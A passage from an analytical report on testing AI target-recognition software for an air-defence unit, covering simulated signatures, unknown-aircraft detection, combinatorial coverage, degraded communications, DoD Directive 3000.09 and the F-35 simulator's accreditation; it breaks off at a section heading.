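
MOCEM searches a vehicle model for shapes that dominate an echo, such as plates and corners, and calculates their reflections with formulas, while Salsa traces rays. Both simulators started from the same vehicle models, so the gap of nearly six percentage points came from how they represent the physics. Combining them helped a little, probably because their errors partly differ, and simulating rough ground helped more. The team also applied domain randomisation to the noise, resolution and background, and slightly altered images to make them harder to classify.

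These results are encouraging for coalition work because they suggest that a rough model of an ally's vehicle can be useful without its secret drawings. But they fall well short of what the air-defence unit needs. At 87.9% accuracy, the network mislabels about one image in eight, whereas the unit's requirement allows only 1% of friendly helicopters to be labelled hostile. Some confusions between types, though not all, would cause a friend to be labelled as an enemy. The network labelled 20.4% of the images of T-72 tanks as T-62s. Counting the two tanks as one class raises overall accuracy to 92.1%, but the two could not be merged if one side drove T-72s and the other drove T-62s.

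The evidence has weaknesses too. As far as the team knows, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field. In the 2026 work, Camus and colleagues chose Salsa's ray density partly by the score on the measured test images, although accuracy hardly changed across the densities they considered adequate. In 2025, Camus and colleagues had reported similar results, without figures, on a different set of measurements. That is a better check because the people who built the simulated data had never seen those measurements.

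### Objects that belong to no known class

An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns even a new kind of object to one of them. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS et al., 2022) reported that existing target recognition algorithms assumed the same classes in training and in use, and did not handle unknown classes well. Open-set recognition aims to give classifiers a reliable way to label an object "unknown".

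A library that lacks certain views of some vehicles can be worse than one that lacks those views of every vehicle. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15-degree and 60-degree depression angles, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, it labelled those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. The network trained on the uneven library mislabelled 89.5% of the 60-degree images of the ten types as one of the other 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate the 60-degree angle with the 30 types it had seen from there.

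Something similar could happen in the air-defence unit if an ally released measurements from only a few angles while the unit had complete data on its own aircraft. The friendly helicopter would then be more likely to be mistaken for another aircraft. Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, but he counted labels and did not report the network's confidence, so his results do not show whether a confidence threshold would have caught them.

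Results with rejection methods vary widely. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a network trained on seven MSTAR vehicles and tested on all ten. Training pushes the known classes towards the edges of the network's internal map, leaving a bounded region for unknown ones. The method scored 89.0%, against 70.1% for the basic network and 73.7% for OpenMax, an older rejection method. About a quarter of the test images showed unknown vehicles, so a network that named every known vehicle correctly but never answered "unknown" would score about 76%. The 89% also combines all kinds of error, so readers can't tell from it how many unknown vehicles received a known name.

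In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) measured detection separately. Using two sets of ship images, they withheld cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers from training, one class at a time. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown ship gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

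The best score in each of the six cases ranged from about 58% to 88%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best of six networks and four scoring methods after seeing the results, which testers facing a truly unknown ship could not do. When tankers were the missing class in one dataset, no network scored above 43% on the usual measure of confidence, which means the networks tended to be more confident about the tankers than about the known ships.

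AUROC can be converted into error rates if we assume that the scores of known and unknown objects follow normal curves of equal width. Suppose the air-defence unit sets its threshold so that the software wrongly labels 5% of known aircraft "unknown". The software would then catch about half of the unknown aircraft with an AUROC of 88%, but only about 9% with an AUROC of 58%. Out of 20 unlisted allied helicopters, it would misidentify about 10 as known aircraft at the higher AUROC and about 18 at the lower.

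Setting the threshold is difficult because testers have examples of only some unknowns. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown. The network's confidence separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, it separated them much less clearly, even though the best threshold barely changed. A threshold that works for one ally's helicopter may therefore fail for another's.

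Some unlisted platforms resemble listed ones. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021), a study of small drones, distinguishes unlisted drones that resemble a family in the database from those that resemble nothing in it. Without a rejection rule, any name a classifier gives the second kind will be wrong. A resemblance helps if both aircraft are friendly but is dangerous if a friendly aircraft's nearest match is hostile.

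### Counting combinations

Testers need to know which conditions their runs have missed. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible combinations of a given number of conditions that appear in at least one test. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems lists combinatorial testing among the methods that operational tests should draw on.

For the air-defence unit, suppose testers choose six factors: 12 platforms, 8 aspects, 4 ranges, 3 weather states, 3 IFF states and 3 interference states. The number of full combinations is

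12 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 10,368.

Pairwise coverage requires much less. Every value of each factor must appear at least once with every value of every other factor, regardless of the remaining factors. The 12 platforms form 12 × (8 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 252, pairs with the values of the other factors. The aspects add 8 × (4 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 104, the ranges add 4 × 9, or 36, and the last three factors form 27 with one another, for a total of 419 pairs.

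Each run includes 15 pairs of values, one for every two of the six factors, so a careful design covers all the pairs in few runs. Testers need at least 96 runs because each of the 12 platforms must appear at each of the 8 aspects, and 96 are enough to cover every pair if the other values are arranged suitably. Those runs include less than 1% of the full combinations.

All 12 platforms are on the national list. The testers then add six allied variants, such as an ally's helicopter with different rotor blades. Each variant forms 21 new pairs with the values of the other five factors, so the total number of pairs rises by 126 to 545. The old test set still covers 419 of them, or 77%, and every missing pair involves an allied variant.

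| Size of combination | National list | With six allied variants | Share that a complete national test set covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 33 | 39 | 85% |
| Pairs | 419 | 545 | 77% |
| Triples | 2,643 | 3,645 | 73% |
| All six factors | 10,368 | 15,552 | 67% |

The tests are complete for the national platforms and have not begun for the allied ones, but an official who saw only "77% pairwise coverage" might think they were about three-quarters finished for every platform. Testers should therefore report coverage for each platform separately. Filling the gap in simulation takes only another 48 runs, eight for each of the six allied variants, but it is harder to obtain a signature for each variant that is good enough to simulate.

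### Full coverage and unsafe software

Even if the testers make those 48 runs and reach 100%, the software could still be unsafe, partly because pairwise testing is designed to find faults triggered by one value or a combination of two. Many faults in ordinary software are of this kind, but a learned classifier may fail only when three or more conditions coincide. For example, it might mislabel one helicopter only when viewing it from behind with no IFF reply. The 144 runs include that helicopter from behind just once, with one of the three IFF states, so the testers will miss the fault unless that run happens to use the silent state.

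Covering every triple on the national list would require at least 384 runs (12 × 8 × 4), which is feasible in many simulations. But one run per combination would probably miss an error that occurs in 1% of cases, even if the testers have chosen the right combination.

Coverage also depends on the list of factors. If every run used aircraft without external loads, and someone then adds load as a seventh factor with three values (none, fuel tanks and weapons), those values form 3 × 39, or 117, new pairs with the 39 values of the other six factors. The existing runs cover 39 of the new pairs, so pairwise coverage drops from 100% to 88%, although neither the tests nor the software has changed. The original 100% was correct for the original list, but that list omitted external load, which alters an aircraft's signature.

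One of Shaya's experiments shows how much an omitted factor can matter. He trained a network on images of vehicles in two simple landscapes. It correctly labelled 96.8% of new images from those landscapes, but only 22.8% of images of the same vehicle types in three more cluttered landscapes. A coverage table of vehicle types would have shown no gap. Blanking out everything outside a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised accuracy in the cluttered landscapes to 30.8%, so the background explained only part of the loss.

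A cell can also count as covered when the signature in it is a guess. Suppose engineers built all six allied variants from pictures, and three of the 12 national platforms also lack validated signatures. The test set covers all 545 pairs, but these nine platforms account for 189 of them (9 × 21). That leaves 356 pairs with validated signatures, so validated coverage is 65%. Reporting both figures would take almost no extra effort and would stop testers from improving their score with guessed signatures.

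No test programme covers everything, and officials have always certified systems on incomplete evidence. A coverage table is still better than an unexamined list of scenarios because it shows which known conditions are missing, but it doesn't show how the software behaves in those conditions. People usually defend incomplete testing by arguing that untested conditions resemble tested ones, and the partial-library experiment is a reason to doubt that for learned classifiers.

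### Operating without the missing data

One option is to make the software safe when it doesn't recognise an aircraft. Besides the fixed rule for valid IFF replies, a second rule could block any engagement recommendation based on the signature alone. This would protect an unlisted helicopter even if the classifier identified it as a hostile type, but it would weaken the defence against a real attacker that showed no other sign of hostile intent. The label "unknown" does not protect an aircraft by itself, since the crew of USS Gettysburg fired on jets they had first seen as unknown contacts.

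Testers can measure how the software handles unfamiliar platforms by withholding each known platform from training in turn. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) uses a version of this method, choosing three of the ten MSTAR vehicles at random as unknowns in each round. For the air-defence unit, testers should report how often the software labels the withheld aircraft hostile. The worst case matters more than the average because the results vary so much between platforms. However, each round requires a new classifier, which may not behave exactly like the one that enters service.

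A classifier may also give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be right, such as "helicopter" instead of a particular model. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried five methods of scoring such answers on artificial classifiers. Some methods rewarded general answers, but how classifiers that gave them ranked against those that gave more specific ones depended heavily on the weights the researchers assigned to each level of detail. Officials would have to set those weights before the test. For the air-defence unit, "helicopter" is a safe answer only if the software doesn't treat all unidentified helicopters as hostile.

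If the unit's own country flies a close relative of the allied helicopter, testers could also use it as a stand-in, fitting it with similar fuel tanks and flying it past the radar. This would give them real echoes, noise and rotor motion, which a computed signature may get wrong, but would not show the effect of the ally's own rotor blades or coating. The ally could fly the actual helicopter past the radar a few times, enough to check the stand-in at several angles without releasing the helicopter's full signature. The countries could also run joint tests in which each keeps its own model private.

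Testers can also build computed stand-ins with two independent simulators. If the classifier labels the same helicopter differently in the two versions, testers should treat that cell as uncovered. Matching labels are weaker evidence of coverage, because both simulators may have used the same inaccurate drawing of the helicopter.

Where none of this is enough, the certificate can exclude the uncovered conditions. Shaya proposes a rule for doing this during operation, in which the system calculates how far the current viewing angle is from the nearest library entry for each candidate type and passes the decision to a human analyst if the gap is large. The rule needs only information the system already has, and it would suit an allied helicopter measured from only a few angles. It cannot help with an aircraft that has no library entry, because that aircraft is never among the candidates. An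 air-defence operator also has far less time than an analyst studying an image.

A restriction such as "do not use against unlisted allied helicopters" has the same problem, because the software would have to recognise the helicopter to apply the restriction. Commanders can instead enforce limits based on place and time, for example by switching off engagement recommendations in any sector where unlisted allied aircraft are due to fly. They would need the ally's current flight plans, and would have to decide in advance what to do if the plans stopped arriving.

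## Testing under degraded or denied communications

Commanders can keep the software away from unlisted allied aircraft only while the allies' flight plans keep arriving. The argument's fourth premise is that the tests cover the communications conditions the unit will face. A link can go dead, deliver messages late, lose some of them, or deliver false ones on time, and each fault can lead the unit into a different mistake.

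### What each condition does to the air-defence unit

Suppose each ally sends the unit one message per second for each aircraft that ally is tracking. Each message gives the aircraft's position, its identity and the time of the measurement.

Communication delays make tracks out of date. If a report takes three seconds to arrive, a helicopter flying at 70 metres per second has moved 210 metres in that time. The software can correct for this by projecting the track forward, provided the clocks agree and the aircraft flies straight. But a jet that enters a 4g turn at 250 metres per second will be about 175 metres from its projected position after three seconds. If another aircraft is closer to that position than the jet is, the software may assign the jet's friendly identity to that aircraft. Varying delay can also put messages out of order, so that an older "unknown" label overwrites a newer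 "friendly" one.

In random loss, each message has the same chance of being lost, whatever happened to the others. This does little harm, because a replacement usually arrives a second later. Burst loss removes many messages in a row, for example while a hill blocks the signal. The software then needs a rule for how long to keep an identity label that it can no longer confirm. If it keeps a friendly helicopter's label too long, it may transfer the label to an attacker that crosses the helicopter's path, and if it drops the label too soon, it will treat the helicopter as unknown.

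A low-capacity link carries some messages and delays or discards the rest. If the allies are tracking 200 aircraft and the link can carry 50 messages a second, each aircraft gets an update every four seconds on average. The sending software may sensibly put hostile tracks first, but the identities of friendly aircraft then go missing more often. A test that discards messages at random would not reproduce this pattern.

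Jamming, or deliberate radio interference, may affect messages in the same way as ordinary burst loss, but the enemy chooses when it starts, and an obvious time is the start of an attack. IFF also works by radio, so the unit may lose the allies' reports and the aircraft's own replies together. A missing reply is then weak evidence about the aircraft's identity, but software that cannot detect the jamming may still treat it as a sign of hostility.

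If jamming reaches one ally but not another, the two end up with conflicting pictures of the airspace. The unit and its three allies have six links between them. If each link works 80% of the time and they fail independently, all six work at once only 26% of the time. If a single cause always takes them all down together, all six work 80% of the time and nobody can communicate for the other 20%. Independent failures therefore tend to produce disagreements about particular aircraft rather than total blackouts.

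False data can come from an enemy imitating an ally's messages or from an ally's mistake. The messages arrive on time and in the right format, so measurements of delay and loss don't reveal the problem. Repetition makes the error worse. Suppose one ally reports an aircraft as hostile, another passes the same report on, and the software treats the two reports as independent. If the odds start even and each report multiplies them by nine, the software will calculate odds of 81 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile, when the evidence supports only 9 to 1. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems requires independent test data to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the air-defence unit, these inputs should include repeated reports.

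Loss of satellite navigation corrupts the contents of messages. If an allied helicopter reports a position two kilometres from its real one, the unit sees a friendly report where there is no radar track, and a radar track two kilometres away that matches no friendly report. Many radio networks also set their clocks by navigation satellites, so a long outage may let the clocks drift apart and make the correction for delay inaccurate.

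When all communications are lost, the unit has only its own sensors and the last information its allies sent. (Even the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a radio relay.) Headquarters can't tell the unit to hold fire, but the operator can still refuse to shoot because he or she sits beside the weapon. If the army moved the operator to a console 20 kilometres away, nobody could intervene after communications were lost.

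### Two links with the same average loss

Suppose a communications link loses 20% of its messages on average. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all of the next five messages is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose the losses come in bursts that last ten seconds on average. Engineers often describe such a link with a model that Edgar Gilbert of Bell Labs published in 1960. In the model's simplest form, the link switches between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. For bursts to average ten seconds, a bad link must have a 10% chance of recovering each second. For the link to be bad 20% of the time, good periods must average 40 seconds, so a good link has a 2.5% chance of failing each second.

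For the next five messages all to go missing, the link must be bad for the first of them and then stay bad four times in a row. The chance of this is

0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.13,

or about 400 times as high as with independent losses. An instrument that displayed only average loss would read 20% for both links.

| Link with 20% average loss | Independent losses | Ten-second bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next five messages all go missing | 0.00032 | 0.13 |
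| Gaps of five or more messages, per hour | About 1 | About 47 |
| Gaps of 30 or more messages, per hour | Practically none | About 3 |

The difference between independent losses and bursts could determine whether the software passes. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software labels 0.2% of friendly helicopters hostile when it has a recent allied report, but 10% once five consecutive messages are lost. With independent losses, the overall rate is still about 0.2%, well within the unit's 1% limit. With bursts, it is 0.87 × 0.2% + 0.13 × 10%, or about 1.5%, which is above the limit. Testers who matched only the average loss would pass software that fails on the real link.

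Bursts also make the average loss harder to measure. An hour of recording contains 3,600 messages, but in this model neighbouring messages are so often lost or delivered together that the recording gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 240 independent messages. That estimate could easily be five percentage points too high or too low. Testers should therefore check that the simulation reproduces the lengths of the gaps on the real link as well as its average loss.

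A simulation can reproduce realistic gaps in communications but place them at the wrong times. Suppose the link is bad for 20% of the day, but for 80% of the time that the unit is under attack. If testers started each simulated attack at a random point in the day's link record, the link would be bad at the start of only about 20% of the attacks.

### From scripted cuts to live jamming

Testers can reproduce many of these conditions without a radio. In a scripted cut, the simulation stops delivering messages at a set time, say after 60 seconds, and resumes 30 seconds later. Every run has the same cut, so this method suits comparisons between two versions of the software. Testers can also place the cut where it is likely to do most harm, such as just after an operator has approved an engagement. But real links seldom stop and resume so abruptly. A signal may fade, return for a second and fade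 again, and a backlog of old messages may arrive all at once when the link recovers.

Network emulation adds real communications software to the test. Testers place a program between the computers to delay, drop or reorder their messages, or to limit how many get through. This can reveal effects that nobody scripted. For example, lost messages can cause delays, because communications software often resends a message if no acknowledgement arrives, and waits twice as long after each failure. If the first wait is one second, a message that gets through on the fourth attempt is seven seconds late (1 + 2 + 4).

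Testers using an emulator choose the losses and delays themselves or replay a recording from an exercise, because the emulator does not calculate why a link fails. A recording stays the same whatever the software does. For example, if a new version responded to losses by sending more messages, it might overload a real link, but the recorded losses would not increase.

A radio-channel model does calculate causes. It works out the strength of the signal at the receiver from the distance, antennas, terrain and interference, and uses this to estimate the chance of losing each message. For instance, the greatest distance at which two antennas can normally "see" each other over smooth ground is about

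d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres and the antenna heights h₁ and h₂ are in metres. Suppose allied helicopters report their positions directly to the air-defence unit, which has a 10-metre mast. A helicopter at 150 metres can reach the unit from about 63 kilometres away, but one at 30 metres only from about 35. The low-flying helicopters, for which the validators had no live data, are therefore also more likely to lose the link. A test that varied altitude and link state independently would understate how often the classifier faces both problems together.

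The channel model leaves out much of the radio's own behaviour, such as how long it takes to find the signal again after a fade. Engineers can approximate this behaviour if they know the radio's waveform (how it encodes information in the transmitted signal), but military waveforms are often secret.

Instead of modeling the radios, testers can connect real ones to the simulation. They replace the antennas with cables and pass the signals through a channel emulator, a device that weakens, delays and distorts them according to the channel model. The radios can then use a secret waveform inside a shielded laboratory. However, real radios work only in real time, so 2,000 ten-minute engagements would take one set of equipment about two weeks, running continuously. The cabled setup also omits the effect of the aircraft's body, which can block the signal during a turn.

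Live jamming on a test range exposes a system to interference with real antennas, aircraft and weather. Because the interference can spread beyond the range, authorities restrict its power, frequencies and hours. Armed forces may also withhold their best jamming techniques if a foreign receiver could record them. As a result, testers get few missions, and the jamming is more restrained than a real enemy's would be.

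The methods work best together. Testers can record communications gaps during live trials, use them to adjust the channel model, check the model against real radios, and then run an emulator thousands of times. The communications model is part of the simulation being accredited, so testers must keep some of the recorded gaps out of the adjustment step and use them to validate the model.

### The lost-communications rule in Directive 3000.09

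Directive 3000.09 contains US policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with limited human control. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an uncrewed platform and its communications degraded or failed, it was not to select and attack a target that no authorised person had chosen.

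The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that rule but has a more general one for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Of these limits, the equivalent passage in the 2012 version mentioned only time.

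A weapon that has lost its communications link may continue an engagement as long as it stays within the limits. If it can't stay within them while the link is down, it has to stop, because no operator input can reach it.

The definitions still contain much of the old prohibition. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special review by senior officials only if they have no intended autonomous mode. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when it loses its communications link has such a mode. Unless it qualified for another exemption, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

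However, the directive no longer contains the outright design rule. A fault that makes a semi-autonomous weapon choose its own target after losing its link now falls under the general duty to minimise failures and their consequences. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that the directive still lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the possible causes of failure.

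The definitions also affect operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Some are exempt from senior review when they defend a staffed installation, even if the weapon is elsewhere on the network. The Department of Defense defines these weapons as ones that let operators intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, including after a weapon failure. Since "failure" includes degraded communications, a weapon that operators can't stop during an outage arguably doesn't meet the definition.

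A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also notes that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Unreliable communications are a good reason to want weapons that can act alone when the link fails, but they also make testing more important, since nobody could correct a weapon's mistakes during an outage.

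According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously are used semi-autonomously only because of doctrine and policy. Testers need to check that losing the communications link cannot switch these weapons to fully autonomous mode.

The directive may soon change again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The 3 September deadline passed without a public replacement.

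### How a test could check the rule

The air-defence unit is semi-autonomous, because its operator chooses every target. The rule is harder to satisfy if the operator works from the remote console. Testers would then cut the link between console and launcher at different moments:

| When testers cut or restore the link | Result that would satisfy the rule |
|---|---|
| Cut before the operator selects a target | The launcher does not fire |
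| Cut after selection but before launch | The launcher engages only the selected target, within the limits, or stops |
| Cut after launch | The missile completes the engagement within the limits or ends it |
| Restored after any of these cuts | No outdated approval takes effect |

The last row is easy to forget. Suppose an operator approves a target, but the link delays the message by 40 seconds. When it arrives, a friendly helicopter may be where the target was. The Department of Defense requires extra testing, at DOT&E's direction, when a software update creates or changes an operating state (a description of the system's status). If the launcher's states are connected, degraded, silent and recovering, there are 12 possible changes from one to another. Testers should include all 12, because a launcher that works correctly while the link stays silent may still make a mistake as the link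 returns.

If the launcher never breaks the rule in 2,000 runs, testers can be 95% confident that it would break it in less than about 0.15% of runs under the same conditions. They shouldn't pool the rows of the table to reach 2,000, because hundreds of runs with communications cut before target selection are no evidence of how the launcher behaves when they are cut just after it.

A lost cancellation is especially dangerous because the launcher may fire on a target that the operator approved and then realised was friendly. The launcher could acknowledge every message, but acknowledgements can be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both ends agree.

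Designers can reduce the danger by making each approval expire unless the console renews it. If the console sends a renewal every second and the approval lapses after five missed ones, the launcher stops soon after it loses contact. A standing approval would lapse about once an hour on the link with independent losses, but about 47 times an hour on the link with bursts. A test with independent losses would therefore confirm that the design is safe but greatly overestimate how often the unit can defend itself.

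The directive also requires a weapon to give its operators transparent feedback on its status. For the air-defence unit, testers could check whether the display shows how long ago each allied identity was updated and whether operators notice when the updates stop.

### The TORVICE trial and the war in Ukraine

In late 2023, the three AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) held a live trial of autonomous vehicles under electronic attack, called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environment (TORVICE). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) reports that the trial took place at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia and was meant to find and fix the vehicles' vulnerabilities.

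In an AUKUS trial, American and British ground vehicles carried out many missions, such as route reconnaissance, while Australia attacked them. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* lists electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on satellite navigation and timing as methods Australia used. InnovationAus reported that the vehicles imitated uncrewed launchers and other ground vehicles that fire at long range.

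Having one country attack vehicles from others was a good idea, because developers who attack their own vehicle may try only what they have prepared for. According to DefenseMirror's *AUKUS Tests AI in Autonomous Vehicles to Defeat Electronic Warfare, Laser* (2024), the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network. Both are useful measures, but the public accounts don't give results for either or mention how the vehicles performed without interference. TORVICE is therefore evidence that three allies can stage such a trial, but it doesn't show how well any of the vehicles coped.

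Testers would need many missions to measure the effect of an attack. Suppose the vehicles completed 19 of 20 missions without interference and 14 of 20 with it. If the attack had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. TORVICE also concerned vehicles that drive themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about software that identifies aircraft.

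The war in Ukraine has produced a lot of experience with failing links, but little of it is in a form that testers can use directly. CSIS describes the continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break the link, and most systems then crash or drift off course. A test programme that concentrated on jamming would miss the last three causes, which can occur without an enemy.

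By the same account, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine alone fields around 400 types. However, CSIS gives no figures for how often links fail, how long the failures last or how many drones are lost to each cause. Testers can use this evidence to decide which conditions to include, but not how often each should occur. Even good figures for one type of drone might not apply to another with a different radio.

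The evidence is also unclear on how far autonomy has replaced the communications link. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true autonomy from the start to the end of a mission, and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine. They could let a drone continue after it loses contact with its operator, but then nobody could correct a misidentified target.

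Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, resembles the air-defence example more than any single drone does. It combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, civilians and allied intelligence, and its functions include friend-or-foe identification. Having many sources helps when one fails, but they can go out of date at different times. The combined picture may then show a drone's current position alongside a friendly vehicle's position from five minutes ago. Testers of such software should delay each source separately as well as cut them all off at once.

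### Are communications easier to simulate than signatures?

Degraded communications are in some ways easier to simulate than sensor inputs. The software either receives a message, at a certain time and with certain contents, or doesn't, and testers can reproduce each of these outcomes exactly. A simulated radar echo, by contrast, may differ from the real one in a detail that only the classifier uses. An ally may also be more willing to lend a sealed radio than to release a helicopter's signature. Testers who know nothing about the enemy's jammers can still cut the link completely and see how the unit manages alone.

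Software that passes a test with no communications can still fail on a poor link. Operators who know that the link is dead can disregard old identities, but a link that delivers one message in ten may keep an outdated identity on the screen. A false message can do more harm than a missing one, so testers also need to cover the conditions between a working link and a dead one.

An adaptive enemy is a more serious problem, because the burst model assumes that the link fails at a fixed rate whatever the unit does, whereas a jammer's crew can watch the unit's response and change their timing. The Department of Defense wants autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and a fixed script can't represent such adversaries. There are also too many possible patterns of message loss to test one by one. If 20% of the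 60 messages in a minute go missing, the 12 lost messages could be any of about 1.4 trillion combinations.

Testers can let a red team, a group that plays the enemy, choose how to disrupt communications and change the conditions during the test. They can also have an algorithm search for the pattern of communication losses that causes the most mistakes. The Department of Defense lists adversarial testing as a method in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they don't show how likely an enemy is to find the same ones. Their realism also depends on the limits testers set for the simulated jammer, which are based on intelligence that may be wrong or outdated.

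The claim therefore holds for what the software does in a given communications condition, which testers can reproduce well. It is much weaker on how often each condition will occur in a war. The signature of an ally's helicopter, by contrast, is hard to reproduce, but the helicopter doesn't change its shape in response to the classifier.

Secret waveforms raise some of the same difficulties as allied signatures. Testing a sealed radio still requires its owner's encryption keys and permission, and probably the owner's staff in the room. The owner may refuse to allow realistic jamming, because the results would show what defeats the radio. Testers would then have to guess how the radio behaves under jamming.

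Crews may react to a failed link in different but understandable ways, which neither an emulator nor a real radio can show. One crew may hold fire until the link returns, while another may conclude that the jamming is the start of an attack and treat the next unknown aircraft as hostile. How crews will react is therefore another question for a virtual test with real crews.

Testers can keep the planned faults secret, but they can surprise each crew only a few times, because after several communications cuts the crew will expect another. Suppose 12 crews each face two surprise cuts, and they fire on a friendly helicopter in three of the 24 cases. Even if all 24 cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Thousands of software runs could establish how often the software makes a given recommendation during an outage to within about a percentage point, but they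 would not narrow the range for how often crews fire on a friendly helicopter.

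## Cost, fidelity and the number of test runs

The argument's fifth premise is that testers can complete enough runs at the fidelity they need. How many they can complete depends on what each run includes, because software alone can go through thousands of simulated engagements in the time a crew needs for a handful. The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) shows how hard it can be to get enough runs at the required fidelity. A government team spent eight years preparing the JSE, which then hosted 64 trials in at most three weeks.

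### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

Most of the F-35's operational test took place in the air. Schmidt (2024), then the head of DOT&E, told a House subcommittee that the test included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events besides the 64 simulated trials. The evaluators needed a simulator because the open-air ranges did not have the dense, layered defences with the latest enemy weapons that they wanted the F-35 to face. They relied on it most for defence against cruise missiles, for which the plan had two open-air trials and 22 simulated ones.

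Aircraft shortages also disrupted the live trials. DOT&E (2024) describes a series in which four F-35s fought enemy fighters and air defences while four more attacked targets on the ground. The plan called for 24 valid trials, which DOT&E later cut to 20, and the test team needed 25 attempts between December 2018 and August 2019 to complete those 20. In 13 of them, so many aircraft were broken or waiting for parts that the team could not fly the planned formations. In five, one of the four enemy aircraft was missing.

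Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was originally developing the simulator. In 2015 the F-35 programme office handed the work to a government team at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland and expected it to finish in 2017. DOT&E reported in 2021 that the completion date had slipped by nearly a year every year because the team had underestimated how hard it would be to integrate and accredit such a complex simulator. The government owned the simulated battlespace, but the aircraft inside it was still Lockheed Martin's digital model, called "F-35 In-A-Box".

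In August 2020 the programme office decided the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, according to the 2021 edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) Three outside research organisations reviewed the project in May 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff. By then the rest of the evaluation was almost over. The last live missile trial took place in June 2021, and for the next 27 months the simulator was the only thing delaying the remaining tests.

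Much of that time went into comparing the simulator, both in parts and as a whole, with data from F-35 flights. This validation kept revealing faults. The 2023 edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* records that in April 2022, 32 faults needed repair before the trials, and in February 2023 six still did. One fault made the simulated display lose track of certain surface-to-air missile threats under some conditions. A pilot might then have flown into a threat that the real aircraft would have shown, and the evaluators would have blamed the F-35 for a fault in the simulator.

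Late in 2022 the operational testers proposed what the Air Force Test Center calls a "non-traditional" approach. They joined the team validating the simulator and took over management of the whole project. This sped up the work, and the F-35 test's executive committee accredited the JSE on 1 September 2023. But it also gave the testers, who were waiting for the simulator, a large part in deciding whether it was good enough, so DOT&E's separate review mattered more than usual.

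The accreditation came with limitations, and the 65 open deficiencies affected the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace, and some of the enemy and friendly models. DOT&E reviewed the testers' plans to work around them and judged that the testing would be adequate. The 64 trials comprised 11 against crewed enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 attacks on defended territory. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the last trial ended on 21 September.

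Schmidt later told Congress that the evaluation as a whole was adequate for the scenarios and conditions in the test plans, which is a narrower claim than that the simulator is realistic in general.

### What the simulator cost

The simulator's price is hard to establish. GAO's 2023 breakdown of the F-35's estimated acquisition cost, $416.2 billion, lists development, procurement and military construction, but not the simulator. Its effect on the schedule is clearer. The Pentagon originally planned to decide on full-rate production in March 2012 and did so in March 2024. In 2022, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* attributed the delay largely to the simulator and warned that the Pentagon would have bought a third of all its F-35s before the decision.

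The simulator helped make the evaluation late, but it can't account for all twelve years, since the original date had passed three years before the government team took over. Manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the trials ended, so the results could no longer influence their purchase.

A late simulator would do similar harm to the air-defence unit. If accrediting it took three years, the army would have to keep the software out of service, field it with less evidence, or restrict it to conditions that live trials had covered.

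### Whether the trials represented allies

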